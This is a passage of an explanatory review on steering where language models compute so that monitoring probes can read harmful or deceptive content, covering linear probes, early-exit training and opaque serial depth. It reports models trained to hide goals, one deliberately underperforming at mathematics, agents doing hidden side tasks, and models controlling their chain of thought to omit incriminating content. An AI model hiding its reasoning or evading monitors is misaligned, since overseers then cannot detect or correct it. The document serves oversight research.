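# Steering where a neural network computes so that monitoring probes can read it

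## What a probe reads, and what it means to move a computation

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network and estimates whether some property is present, for example whether a user's request is harmful or whether the model's own answer is deceptive. Developers of large language models use probes as monitors because probes work on numbers the model has already computed, and so add very little computation. But a probe can only work if the property is present in those numbers, in a form that a small classifier can pick out, at the point in the network where the probe reads. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this. It rewards the model for predicting text, and the place where a given piece of content becomes readable is a by-product. Can training methods or changes of architecture put the content where a probe reads, and how much ability does the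 model lose as a result?

The question is practical because probes already check whether requests to Google's Gemini models seek help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind these probes. The paper's probes read a single layer in the middle of the model, and the best of them performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

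### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each token. Every layer reads this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds something to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer as two additions:

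h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Attention brings in information from other tokens, the MLP (a small feed-forward network) transforms each token's vector on its own, and Norm rescales the vector first. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer writes can stay available to all later layers, although a later layer can erase it by adding its negative.

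A linear probe computes a single number from an activation x:

s = w · x + b

The vector w holds one weight per coordinate, and b is an offset. To fit the probe, a researcher collects activations for labelled examples and uses logistic regression to adjust w and b until the scores, converted to probabilities between 0 and 1, match the labels as closely as possible. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a typical example. The activation is the residual stream after one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, and the training set is XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones). The layer and token position are together called the read-out point. Shifting an activation at right angles to w, however far, does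 not change the score, because the probe responds only to movement along w.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. With 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, there are 50,000 pairs to compare, and the AUC is the share in which the unsafe prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC needs no decision threshold, which is convenient for research, but a working monitor must have one, so AUC somewhat overstates how well a probe works in practice. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public benchmark.

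A high AUC also doesn't show what a probe has picked up. A probe can do well by recognising particular words, so careful studies compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, the margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded dangerous, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

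### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activation at each layer is just two numbers, and we give the model two harmful and two harmless prompts. The table shows their activations at layer 10, at layer 20, and at layer 20 after further training has rotated the whole space by 90 degrees.

| Prompt | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 20 after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
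| Harmful B | (−1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Harmless C | (1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Harmless D | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |

The property is easy to read at layer 20. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives both harmful prompts a score of 2 and both harmless prompts a score of −2, so its AUC is 1.0.

At layer 10, the harmful prompts sit at two opposite corners of a square and the harmless ones at the other two, so no straight line separates them and every choice of w gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. The information is still present, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The layers between 10 and 20 compute this product, double it and write it into the first coordinate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe does not show that the content is missing. A richer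 probe may find it. In Lee and Kondor (2026), *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, probes that include products of coordinates beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUC on a task that depends on agreement between tokens. Results from richer probes are more ambiguous, though, since a powerful enough classifier may be solving the problem itself.

When applied after the turn with its weights frozen, the layer 20 probe scores the harmful prompts −1 and 1 and the harmless ones 1 and −1, so its AUC falls to 0.5. A new probe fitted to the turned activations has weights w = (0, 1) and separates the prompts perfectly, so the information is still there. Lee and Kondor state that if an invertible linear map g (with or without a shift) changes the coordinates, then a probe f has an exact counterpart that undoes g before applying f, which gives every input its old score.

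A smaller turn does less damage. After 30 degrees, the frozen probe scores the harmful prompts 1.23 and 2.23 and the harmless ones −1.23 and −2.23, so it still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Real models seem to behave more like this case. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors that developers had made by further training. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03, and probes trained on the successors themselves were only slightly better than the frozen ones. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so part of the turn can go into directions that the probe ignores. None of this training pushed against the probe, so the result may not hold for training that does.

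### Where probes read best in unmodified models

Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by running a layer sweep, in which they fit one probe per layer and compare the results on held-out examples. The best layers for detecting harmful content are mostly in the middle or upper middle of the network, and layers close to the best one often perform about as well.

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of three chat models of about eight billion parameters to find which best separated harmful from safe responses. The best layers were 20 for Qwen3, 14 for Llama 3.1 and 34 for InternLM3, with accuracies of 83%, 84% and 86% on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. When they repeated the Qwen and Llama comparisons with longer responses and several random seeds, the layers they had picked came within 0.25 percentage points of the best. In Tsatsos's study, the best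 layer for Llama 3.1 varied between 12 and 23 depending on which prompts were held out, which also suggests that many neighbouring layers work about equally well. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that single-layer probes for harmfulness in the smaller Qwen3-4B also peaked in the middle layers, with an F1 score (a balance of missed cases and false alarms) of about 79%, and did worse at the last layer.

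The pattern has exceptions, which matter when a read-out point has to be fixed in advance. Several come from work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or tool output that the model will read. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares six models. The middle layer was best for three of them, 0.04 AUC below the best for two Nemotron models, and 0.08 below for Qwen3.5, whose best layers came early. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also reports a very early peak for one Qwen3.5 model, and finds broad plateaus in some of its eight models and narrow peaks in others. Yet *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) finds that malicious and benign inputs are easiest to separate linearly at about two thirds of the depth of that same model, Qwen3.5-9B. The best layer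 therefore seems to depend on the property and the data as well as on the model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found such a difference within one set of models, where probes for harmful behaviour peaked around layers 32 to 48, while probes for the models' assessments of themselves were above 0.9 from layer 8 onward.

The token position a probe reads can matter more than the layer. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), no single read-out point was best for every dataset. A probe on layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B classified 71% of one prompt-injection dataset correctly when it read the last token of the user's message, but 29% when it read the final token of the prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it classified 43% correctly from the last token of the user's message and 65% from the final token of the prompt.

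Refusal differs from harmfulness, since a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fitted separate probes for the two properties in Qwen2.5 models. The refusal probe was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome in layers 20 to 26 of the 36-layer model and layers 15 to 19 of the 28-layer model. Later fine-tuning also disturbed the representations of harmful inputs most, relative to harmless ones, in these layers.

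### How models use their depth

A sweep shows where content is readable, but researchers have to interfere with the model to find where it performs the computation. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half hardly affected what the model computed for later tokens, although it still mattered for the token being predicted. They interpret this to mean that the first half gathers and combines information, and the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token. The main results rest on ten random problems, but they saw similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

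Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found a somewhat larger role for the second half of the network. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the model's provisional predictions in the first half, and the model chose between them later. To check this, they used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They took activations from a run in which the model was labelling a sentence as positive or negative and inserted them, at the same layer, while it was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came after a transition layer.

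Together these studies offer a plausible reason for the mid-network peak in the layer sweeps. By the middle of the network, the model has gathered the information it needs about the input, and later layers increasingly turn the vector into a next-token prediction, which lies along partly different directions. The studies also suggest a limit for monitors, since a probe at half depth may read what a request is about before the model has computed how to respond.

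### Three senses of moving a computation

Proposals to make a model easier to monitor often speak of moving or localising a computation, and the words cover three different changes.

One way to move a computation is to change its depth. In the two-dimensional example, the model would finish its multiplication by layer 10 instead of layer 20. A monitor at layer 10 could then read the result, and the layers above could do other work or be left out.

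Moving a computation can also mean changing its form at the same depth. The content is already in the activation, but it is mixed or lies along an unknown direction, and training puts it along a direction that a linear probe can read. This is not sharply distinct from a change of depth, because writing the product at layer 10 means computing it there. The two differ in what the rest of the model does. Training could add a readable copy at layer 10 while the later layers still do the multiplication and don't use the copy.

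The last is a change in which of the network's parameters perform a computation. Parameters are the weights set by training, and they stay fixed while activations change with every input. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the parameters that produce refusal. They copied chosen weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, then counted refusals on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair, copying all the MLP weights produced refusals on 19, 17 and 27 of 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. They also ran six searches that added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, choosing the most useful block at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. The samples were small, and adding more blocks sometimes lowered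 refusals, so the blocks' effects do not simply add up.

Confining a computation to known weights makes it possible to delete or protect those weights. Knowing the weights is not enough to determine where a monitor should read, because their output enters the residual stream and may be easiest to read several layers higher.

### Stored and used

The copy that later layers ignore is stored but not used, a distinction that matters in all work on probes. Content is stored at a layer if a fresh probe can recover it from the activations there, and it is used if the model's later computation depends on it. A probe measures only storage, because it takes an activation as input and doesn't test what the model does next. Suppose the layer after layer 20 reads only the second coordinate. The first coordinate, which encodes harmfulness, then doesn't affect the model's answer, but the probe still scores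 1.0.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activation and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction a probe reads, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance suffered. Models often make little use of information that a probe can read. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3 14B often stored the relation between a concept and its parent category in linearly readable form, but changing the directions involved had only a weak effect on its output.

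Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a well-known truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of simpler features, and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they line up with the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. About 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's own score.

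The mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses can also vary with depth. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects in simple images and compared probes with activation patching at each layer. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the total from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet patching those vectors changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect. Choosing layers by probe accuracy alone would therefore have picked ones where these vectors no longer affected the answer. The model is small and the task artificial, so the result doesn't show how common this mismatch is.

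Zhu and colleagues studied a case closer to monitoring by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning problems. Afterwards, a newly trained probe still separated harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled had risen from 10% to 20% in one and from 13% to 25% in the other. At every layer, the accuracy of the probe for refusal fell to that of always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because both models still did not fulfil about three quarters or more of the harmful requests, and nobody removed the harm direction to test whether the models used it. Still, a monitor that read harmfulness would have kept working while the models' behaviour got worse.

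Storage may therefore be enough for a monitor, but it may not be secure. If nothing downstream depends on the readable content, the model could lose it without performing worse, which affects whether a known read-out point is easier to evade.

### Reading many layers at once

The main alternative to steering where a model computes is to leave the model unchanged and build a better probe. This works on existing models and does not reduce their capabilities. If the best layer varies with the model and the property, using a probe that reads many layers avoids having to guess which one to read.

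Jiao and colleagues selected the most informative coordinates at every layer, weighted each layer by how well its own probe performed, and trained a small neural network on the combined coordinates. This raised F1 by about 8 points over single-layer probes. Some of the gain may come from the nonlinear network rather than the extra layers, since the comparison changes both.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the strongest results so far. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to think false, and tested them on agents that carry out a hidden side task during ordinary computer work. All their probes use six layers spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest fits a linear probe to each layer and averages the scores, while the most elaborate, a small transformer, reads the layers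 and tokens jointly. Their best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the text of the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, the simple average came within 0.05 of the joint probes. The joint probes did clearly better on Kimi K3, scoring 0.98 against 0.89, but they also read more tokens, so combining layers may not fully explain the difference.

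Any method that alters the model should have to improve on these results, at least where a developer can feasibly read several layers. But reading more layers helps only if the model represents the information somewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to hold a hidden goal and deny it. On one of them, which deliberately underperforms at mathematics, the probe's AUC was only 0.63. They argue that this model did not represent itself as having the goal when asked without context. The AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

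## Early-exit training: answering from earlier layers

Developers can train a model to finish its computation in earlier layers instead of building a better probe. In early exit, a model applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and outputs the resulting token without running the later layers. Engineers developed the technique to make models faster, but it is also the most direct way to change the depth of a computation. If the top half of the network doesn't run, all the computation that determined the token happened in the bottom half.

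Unmodified models gain little from exiting early. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) applied the unembedding after every layer of Llama 1 7B while the model completed a short Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The model needed all 32 layers to predict even an easy token, the "for" that opens a loop. For another token, the provisional prediction was "range" by layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then changed back. This was a single prompt, but it illustrates why they trained models to depend less on their later layers.

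### How LayerSkip works

LayerSkip changes training in two ways. One is layer dropout, in which the model skips randomly chosen layers during training. If xₗ is the residual stream entering layer l, and fₗ(xₗ) is what that layer would add, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + M(pₗ) · fₗ(xₗ)

M(pₗ) is 0 with probability pₗ, in which case the model skips the layer, and 1 otherwise. The probability rises with depth:

pₗ = S(t) · D(l) · p_max, where D(l) = 2^(l/(L−1)) − 1

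The L layers are numbered from 0 to L−1, so D(l) grows from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, and p_max is the highest skipping rate. In a 32-layer model with p_max = 0.1, the model always runs layer 0, skips layer 16 on about 4% of training examples and skips the last layer on 10%. The factor S(t) varies the rate over time. Elhoushi and colleagues kept it at 1 when they started from a trained model and raised it from 0 to 1 when they trained from scratch.

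The other change is an early-exit loss. Ordinary training compares only the last layer's prediction with the actual next token. LayerSkip also scores predictions from the layers below:

J = Σ wₗ · CE(g(xₗ₊₁), Y)

Here g is the output head (a final normalisation and the unembedding), Y is the actual next token, and CE is cross-entropy, the standard language-modelling loss. The weights wₗ sum to 1. Before this scaling, they are

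e(l) = e_scale · (0 + 1 + … + l) for every layer below the last

e(L−1) = (L−1) + e_scale · (0 + 1 + … + (L−2)) for the last layer

With 32 layers and e_scale = 0.2, the last layer has a weight of 124 and the sixteenth a weight of 24, so mistakes in the last layer are still penalized the most. Scoring every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so Elhoushi and colleagues used only some of the exits at each step. For Llama 2 7B, they used four of the 32, in rotation.

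All the exits share one output head, whereas many earlier designs gave each exit its own. Layer dropout makes the upper layers unreliable, so training favours doing the necessary computation in lower layers. But the early-exit loss can also fall without any computation moving to an earlier layer, because the lower layers may start writing what they already contain along directions that the shared head can read, or the head may adapt to them.

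Exiting early still makes the output worse, so LayerSkip adds a checking step called self-speculative decoding. The first E layers draft several tokens one at a time. The remaining layers then process the whole draft in parallel, which is faster than generating each token with the full model, and the model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's prediction. If the draft is "the cat sat in" and the full model predicts the same first three words but then "on", the output becomes "the cat sat on". Drafting and checking both use the first E layers, so the model stores those layers' results from drafting and reuses them for checking.

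Checking also helps monitoring, because every token that reaches the user has passed through all the layers, so a probe can still read any of them. With plain early exit, a probe above the exit layer has no activations to read.

### Gains at half depth, losses at full depth

Elhoushi and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B and 13B on 52 billion tokens of text and code, and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. The table compares two of these models with the originals, at half depth and at the last layer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the other two tests ask for short written answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

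| Test (original → LayerSkip) | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | Llama 2 7B, layer 32 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Llama 3 8B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | 1,900 → 8.1 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.6 → 5.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (%) | 0.1 → 4.1 | 25.1 → 23.2 | 0 → 4.6 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 0.6 → 11.8 | 58.5 → 56.8 | 0 → 14.8 | 65.5 → 62.5 |

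Training greatly improved perplexity at half depth. For Llama 2 7B, the gap in loss between layer 16 and the last layer shrank from 6.1 nats to 0.6 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). But the ability to answer questions at half depth mostly did not improve with it. The trained model answered 4% of NaturalQuestions correctly at half depth, against 23% at full depth. Elhoushi and colleagues point out that a written answer takes several tokens and one early error can spoil the rest, while a multiple-choice answer only requires choosing one of four tokens. This probably explains part of the difference, but the model still seems to have learned to predict ordinary text from its lower half without learning to recall most facts there.

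The half-depth results also depend on whether the output head can read the form in which a layer holds information. The original Llama 2 13B, with no early-exit training, scored 49.2% on MMLU at half depth and 55.2% at the last layer. Much of what it needed to choose an answer was therefore already present at half depth, in a form that the output head could read. The original Llama 3 8B scored barely above chance at half depth, and its perplexity there was about as bad as guessing at random among its roughly 128,000 tokens. Its lower half may still have computed useful information, because the output head had never been trained to read those layers, and a newly trained probe might have found a good deal.

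With all layers running, Llama 2 lost little accuracy, while Llama 3 8B lost six points on MMLU and nine (from 54.2% to 45.0%) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was harder to adapt because its middle layers started so far from readable predictions. They attribute this to its longer original training, on 8 trillion tokens rather than Llama 2's 2 trillion. If they are right, adding early exits to a finished model could reduce accuracy more as training runs grow, and it would be better to include them from the start.

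The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the original models did not receive the extra training data. In a better-controlled test, Elhoushi and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 26 billion tokens, with and without LayerSkip. LayerSkip again improved exits from the lower layers, and the last layer got slightly worse on some tasks and better on others. With so little training, some multiple-choice scores were close to chance, and the paper leaves them out.

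LayerSkip had a larger effect when training focused on one narrow task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, where only an exact match counts as correct. When stopped at layer 12 of 24, the ordinary version got none right and the LayerSkip version got 77%, though the LayerSkip version scored three points lower at the last layer. When later layers checked the early predictions, generation ran 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as in models trained without LayerSkip, depending on the model and task.

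### Rewarding early exits to push reasoning into text

Later work instead uses early exit to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. But a model can also reason inside its activations. When the next token is easy to predict, most layers have spare capacity, and training can lead the model to use it for planning ahead. *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing that spare capacity so that the model has to work through difficult problems in writing.

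Early-exit training adds a small exit head after every fifth layer. Each head uses the activation to compute an exit probability, and the model randomly exits with that probability. After a token exits, its residual stream passes unchanged to the unembedding, and the upper layers use this frozen vector when later tokens attend to that token. If a token exits at layer 15, a probe at layer 20 therefore receives the layer-15 activation, which may look quite different from the activations used to fit the probe. The safest place to probe would be at or below the lowest exit.

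Training has two stages. In the first, self-distillation, the original model serves as a teacher. Pavlova and colleagues compare each layer's prediction with the final one and use the difference to set target exit probabilities, and the modified model learns to match both these targets and the teacher's predictions. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_task − λ · (average exit layer) − β · D_KL

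R_task rewards correct answers. D_KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from the original model's, and β sets the penalty for that drift. Raising λ penalizes depth more heavily, so a developer could set it high where oversight matters most and low where performance matters most.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B on theory-of-mind problems, which test whether a model can track what the characters in a story know and believe. Over five runs, average layer use fell from 98% to about 95%, and some runs reached 90%. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, so the trained model was more accurate than the unmodified one, but its answers were slightly less coherent. The rise in accuracy is weak evidence in favour of exiting early, because training also rewarded correct answers and each checkpoint was tested on only 60 prompts.

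The reduction in depth is small. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so 95% is about 34. Pavlova and colleagues report that the model mostly learned to drop the last layer, with earlier exits on very predictable tokens such as the "-talk" in "walkie-talkie". If Csordás and colleagues are right that the upper layers mainly refine the next token, skipping these layers would affect planning ahead the least. Pavlova and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and did not test whether the written reasoning became more faithful or easier to monitor.

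### Opaque serial depth

Such designs try to limit opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that a human can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this quantity formally. The paper starts from the fact that a transformer can do a vast number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence before it must output a token. If a task needs more sequential steps than that, the model must pass intermediate results through its written reasoning.

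To measure it, they describe the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines at most two numbers. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit computing the same function:

Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P)

The circuits must be of reasonable size, because a huge lookup table could compute anything in very few steps. Researchers then mark some points as readable, usually the tokens, and measure the greatest depth between them. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds.

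For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9 steps. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple nonlinearity. The second takes 4, because each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the nonlinearity (1 step). The output takes 3, with 1 step of multiplication and 2 of addition. Widening a layer adds few steps because adding n numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ n steps, but each extra layer adds its full depth. By the same method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain bounds of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

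The weak point is deciding what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule. A step counts as readable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pretraining, if it can still output only the tokens it learned then, and if nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Training must also not pass gradients back through the step, because they could turn its output into a private code. Developers can apply this rule to a design before they train the model, but ordinary later training never changes the result. A model whose chain of thought has degenerated into gibberish has the same depth as one that reasons in clear English, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

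They also simplify the arithmetic by allowing any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single step, which means their figures are not comparable with the Gemma bounds above. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden width d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. A model the size of Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens, which gives 4 · 12 + 12 + 17 = 77 steps per layer and 2,464 in all. Suppose it reasons for 100 tokens before answering. If it writes those tokens out, its opaque depth remains 2,464 because each token is readable. With latent reasoning, it instead feeds its final activation back in as the next input 100 times, so nothing is readable until the end and the depth is 246,400. The table adds two intermediate designs.

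| Design, based on the same 32 layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Exit at layer 16 for every token | 1,232 |
| All layers, with written reasoning of any length | 2,464 |
| All layers run four times before each token | 9,856 |
| 100 steps of latent reasoning | 246,400 |

Neither early-exit method lowers the bound on opaque serial depth. LayerSkip with checking produces the same tokens as its full network would, so it has the full network's depth. Its layer-16 drafts are readable, but the upper layers continue from the stored activations. Rewarded early exit penalises the average exit layer, but opaque serial depth is a maximum, so a single token that runs through every layer keeps it at 2,464. Only a fixed cap on the exit layer would lower it. The average still has some value, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the distribution of depths in actual use informative, though they expect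 the maximum to matter most.

The definition also counts an activation as opaque even when a probe monitors it. A deception probe reads only one property of the activation vector, so adding probes, even useful ones, doesn't reduce a model's opaque serial depth.

### The depth of OpenAI's models

Commercial pressure may lead developers to use more depth per token. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model partly as a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. In Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, several safety researchers worry less about Astra itself than about other developers copying the design and adding more loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's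 frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (post reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, 2026).

This statement is useful but hard to check, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. It is also consistent with a substantial increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They found that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual pace. The statement dates from September, so it does not cover models released since.

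Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor of that paper, raised a different objection, that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and may be able to raise it easily. One precedent is Huginn, an academic looped model that was trained with up to 32 loops and then run with 64. However, the essay on Astra cites larger looped models that use only two to four loops, which suggests that adding many more may not be worth the computation.

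Researchers also disagree about how much a factor of two in depth matters. The essay cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. If so, doubling the layers would multiply that length by about six. But the estimate has known confounders, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Another estimate in the essay is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in a sabotage test. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, reports that specialists in circuit complexity think a limit on depth offers little protection unless it is very low.

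OpenAI reports that its models' written reasoning has become a less reliable way to understand them. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives three reasons for the trend: models mix their reasoning with communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Greater network depth could contribute to the third, although Pachocki attributes the trend to causes other than architecture. He sees value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read the model's activations, which would make it more important to know where in the network to read.

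### Why an early prediction is not an early safety judgement

A model that can answer from layer 16 may not have judged by that layer whether the request is harmful, as the two-dimensional example from the previous section shows. At layer 10, a prompt was harmful if the product of its two coordinates was positive and harmless if it was negative. Suppose the right next token is "The" when the first coordinate is positive and "A" when it is negative. An output head that reads the first coordinate then predicts every token correctly at layer 10, and the early-exit loss there is close to its minimum. But every linear probe for harmfulness at that layer has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The model still has to multiply the two coordinates, and the loss doesn't reward it for doing so sooner.

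Most tokens in real text can be predicted without judging whether a request is harmful. For example, "walkie-talkie" ends the same way in a harmless request and a dangerous one. The judgement affects the prediction at only a few positions, chiefly at the start of a reply, where the model either refuses or begins to comply. Even there, the early-exit loss rewards a readable decision about what to write, and a model can recognise harm without deciding to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models recognised harmful requests but complied with more of them. The loss can also reward an early refusal only if the training data contains refusals. Elhoushi and colleagues continued training on general text and code, which does little to train the model to decide early whether to refuse.

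Early-exit training could even make harmfulness harder for a probe to read. Harmfulness is usually easiest to read in the middle layers, perhaps because those layers are not yet devoted to predicting the next token, and early-exit training pushes them towards that task. Information about harmfulness might then become readable at a lower layer, stay in the same layer along a different direction, or be partly displaced by information that helps predict the next token. The next section covers measurements of how output pressure changes the geometry of middle layers, which are relevant to judging which outcome is more likely.

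Fitting safety probes before and after early-exit training would directly test whether the training makes safety information readable at earlier layers. The LayerSkip experiments measure text prediction, task performance and speed, and Pavlova and colleagues measured accuracy, coherence and layer use, so neither study answers this question. A good test would compare a LayerSkip model with one trained on the same extra data in the ordinary way, since further training alone can change the directions that probes read. Researchers would fit a new probe at every layer of both models and check whether the layer where probes work best had moved earlier. They would then remove the probe's direction at the exit layer and count refusals, to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads or only stores it.

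## Pressing layers toward the output, or giving them a fixed coordinate system

Early-exit training rewards lower layers for predicting the next token, which could crowd out other content that a probe might read there. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measures how pressure toward the output affects a model's middle layers, then tries the reverse, holding the early layers away from the output and fixing the coordinate system they work in. All its models follow the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, activations of 768 numbers and 125 million parameters, and each was trained from scratch on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Because the paper covers only one architecture, one size and one dataset, its results may not carry over to models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

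### Where an ordinary model does its work

Oskin measures how closely a layer's work relates to the output by passing what attention or the MLP adds to the residual stream through the final normalisation and the unembedding. This gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The angle between these scores and the model's final scores shows how far the addition supports the prediction. At 0° the addition favours the same tokens in the same proportions, and at 90° it neither supports nor opposes the prediction.

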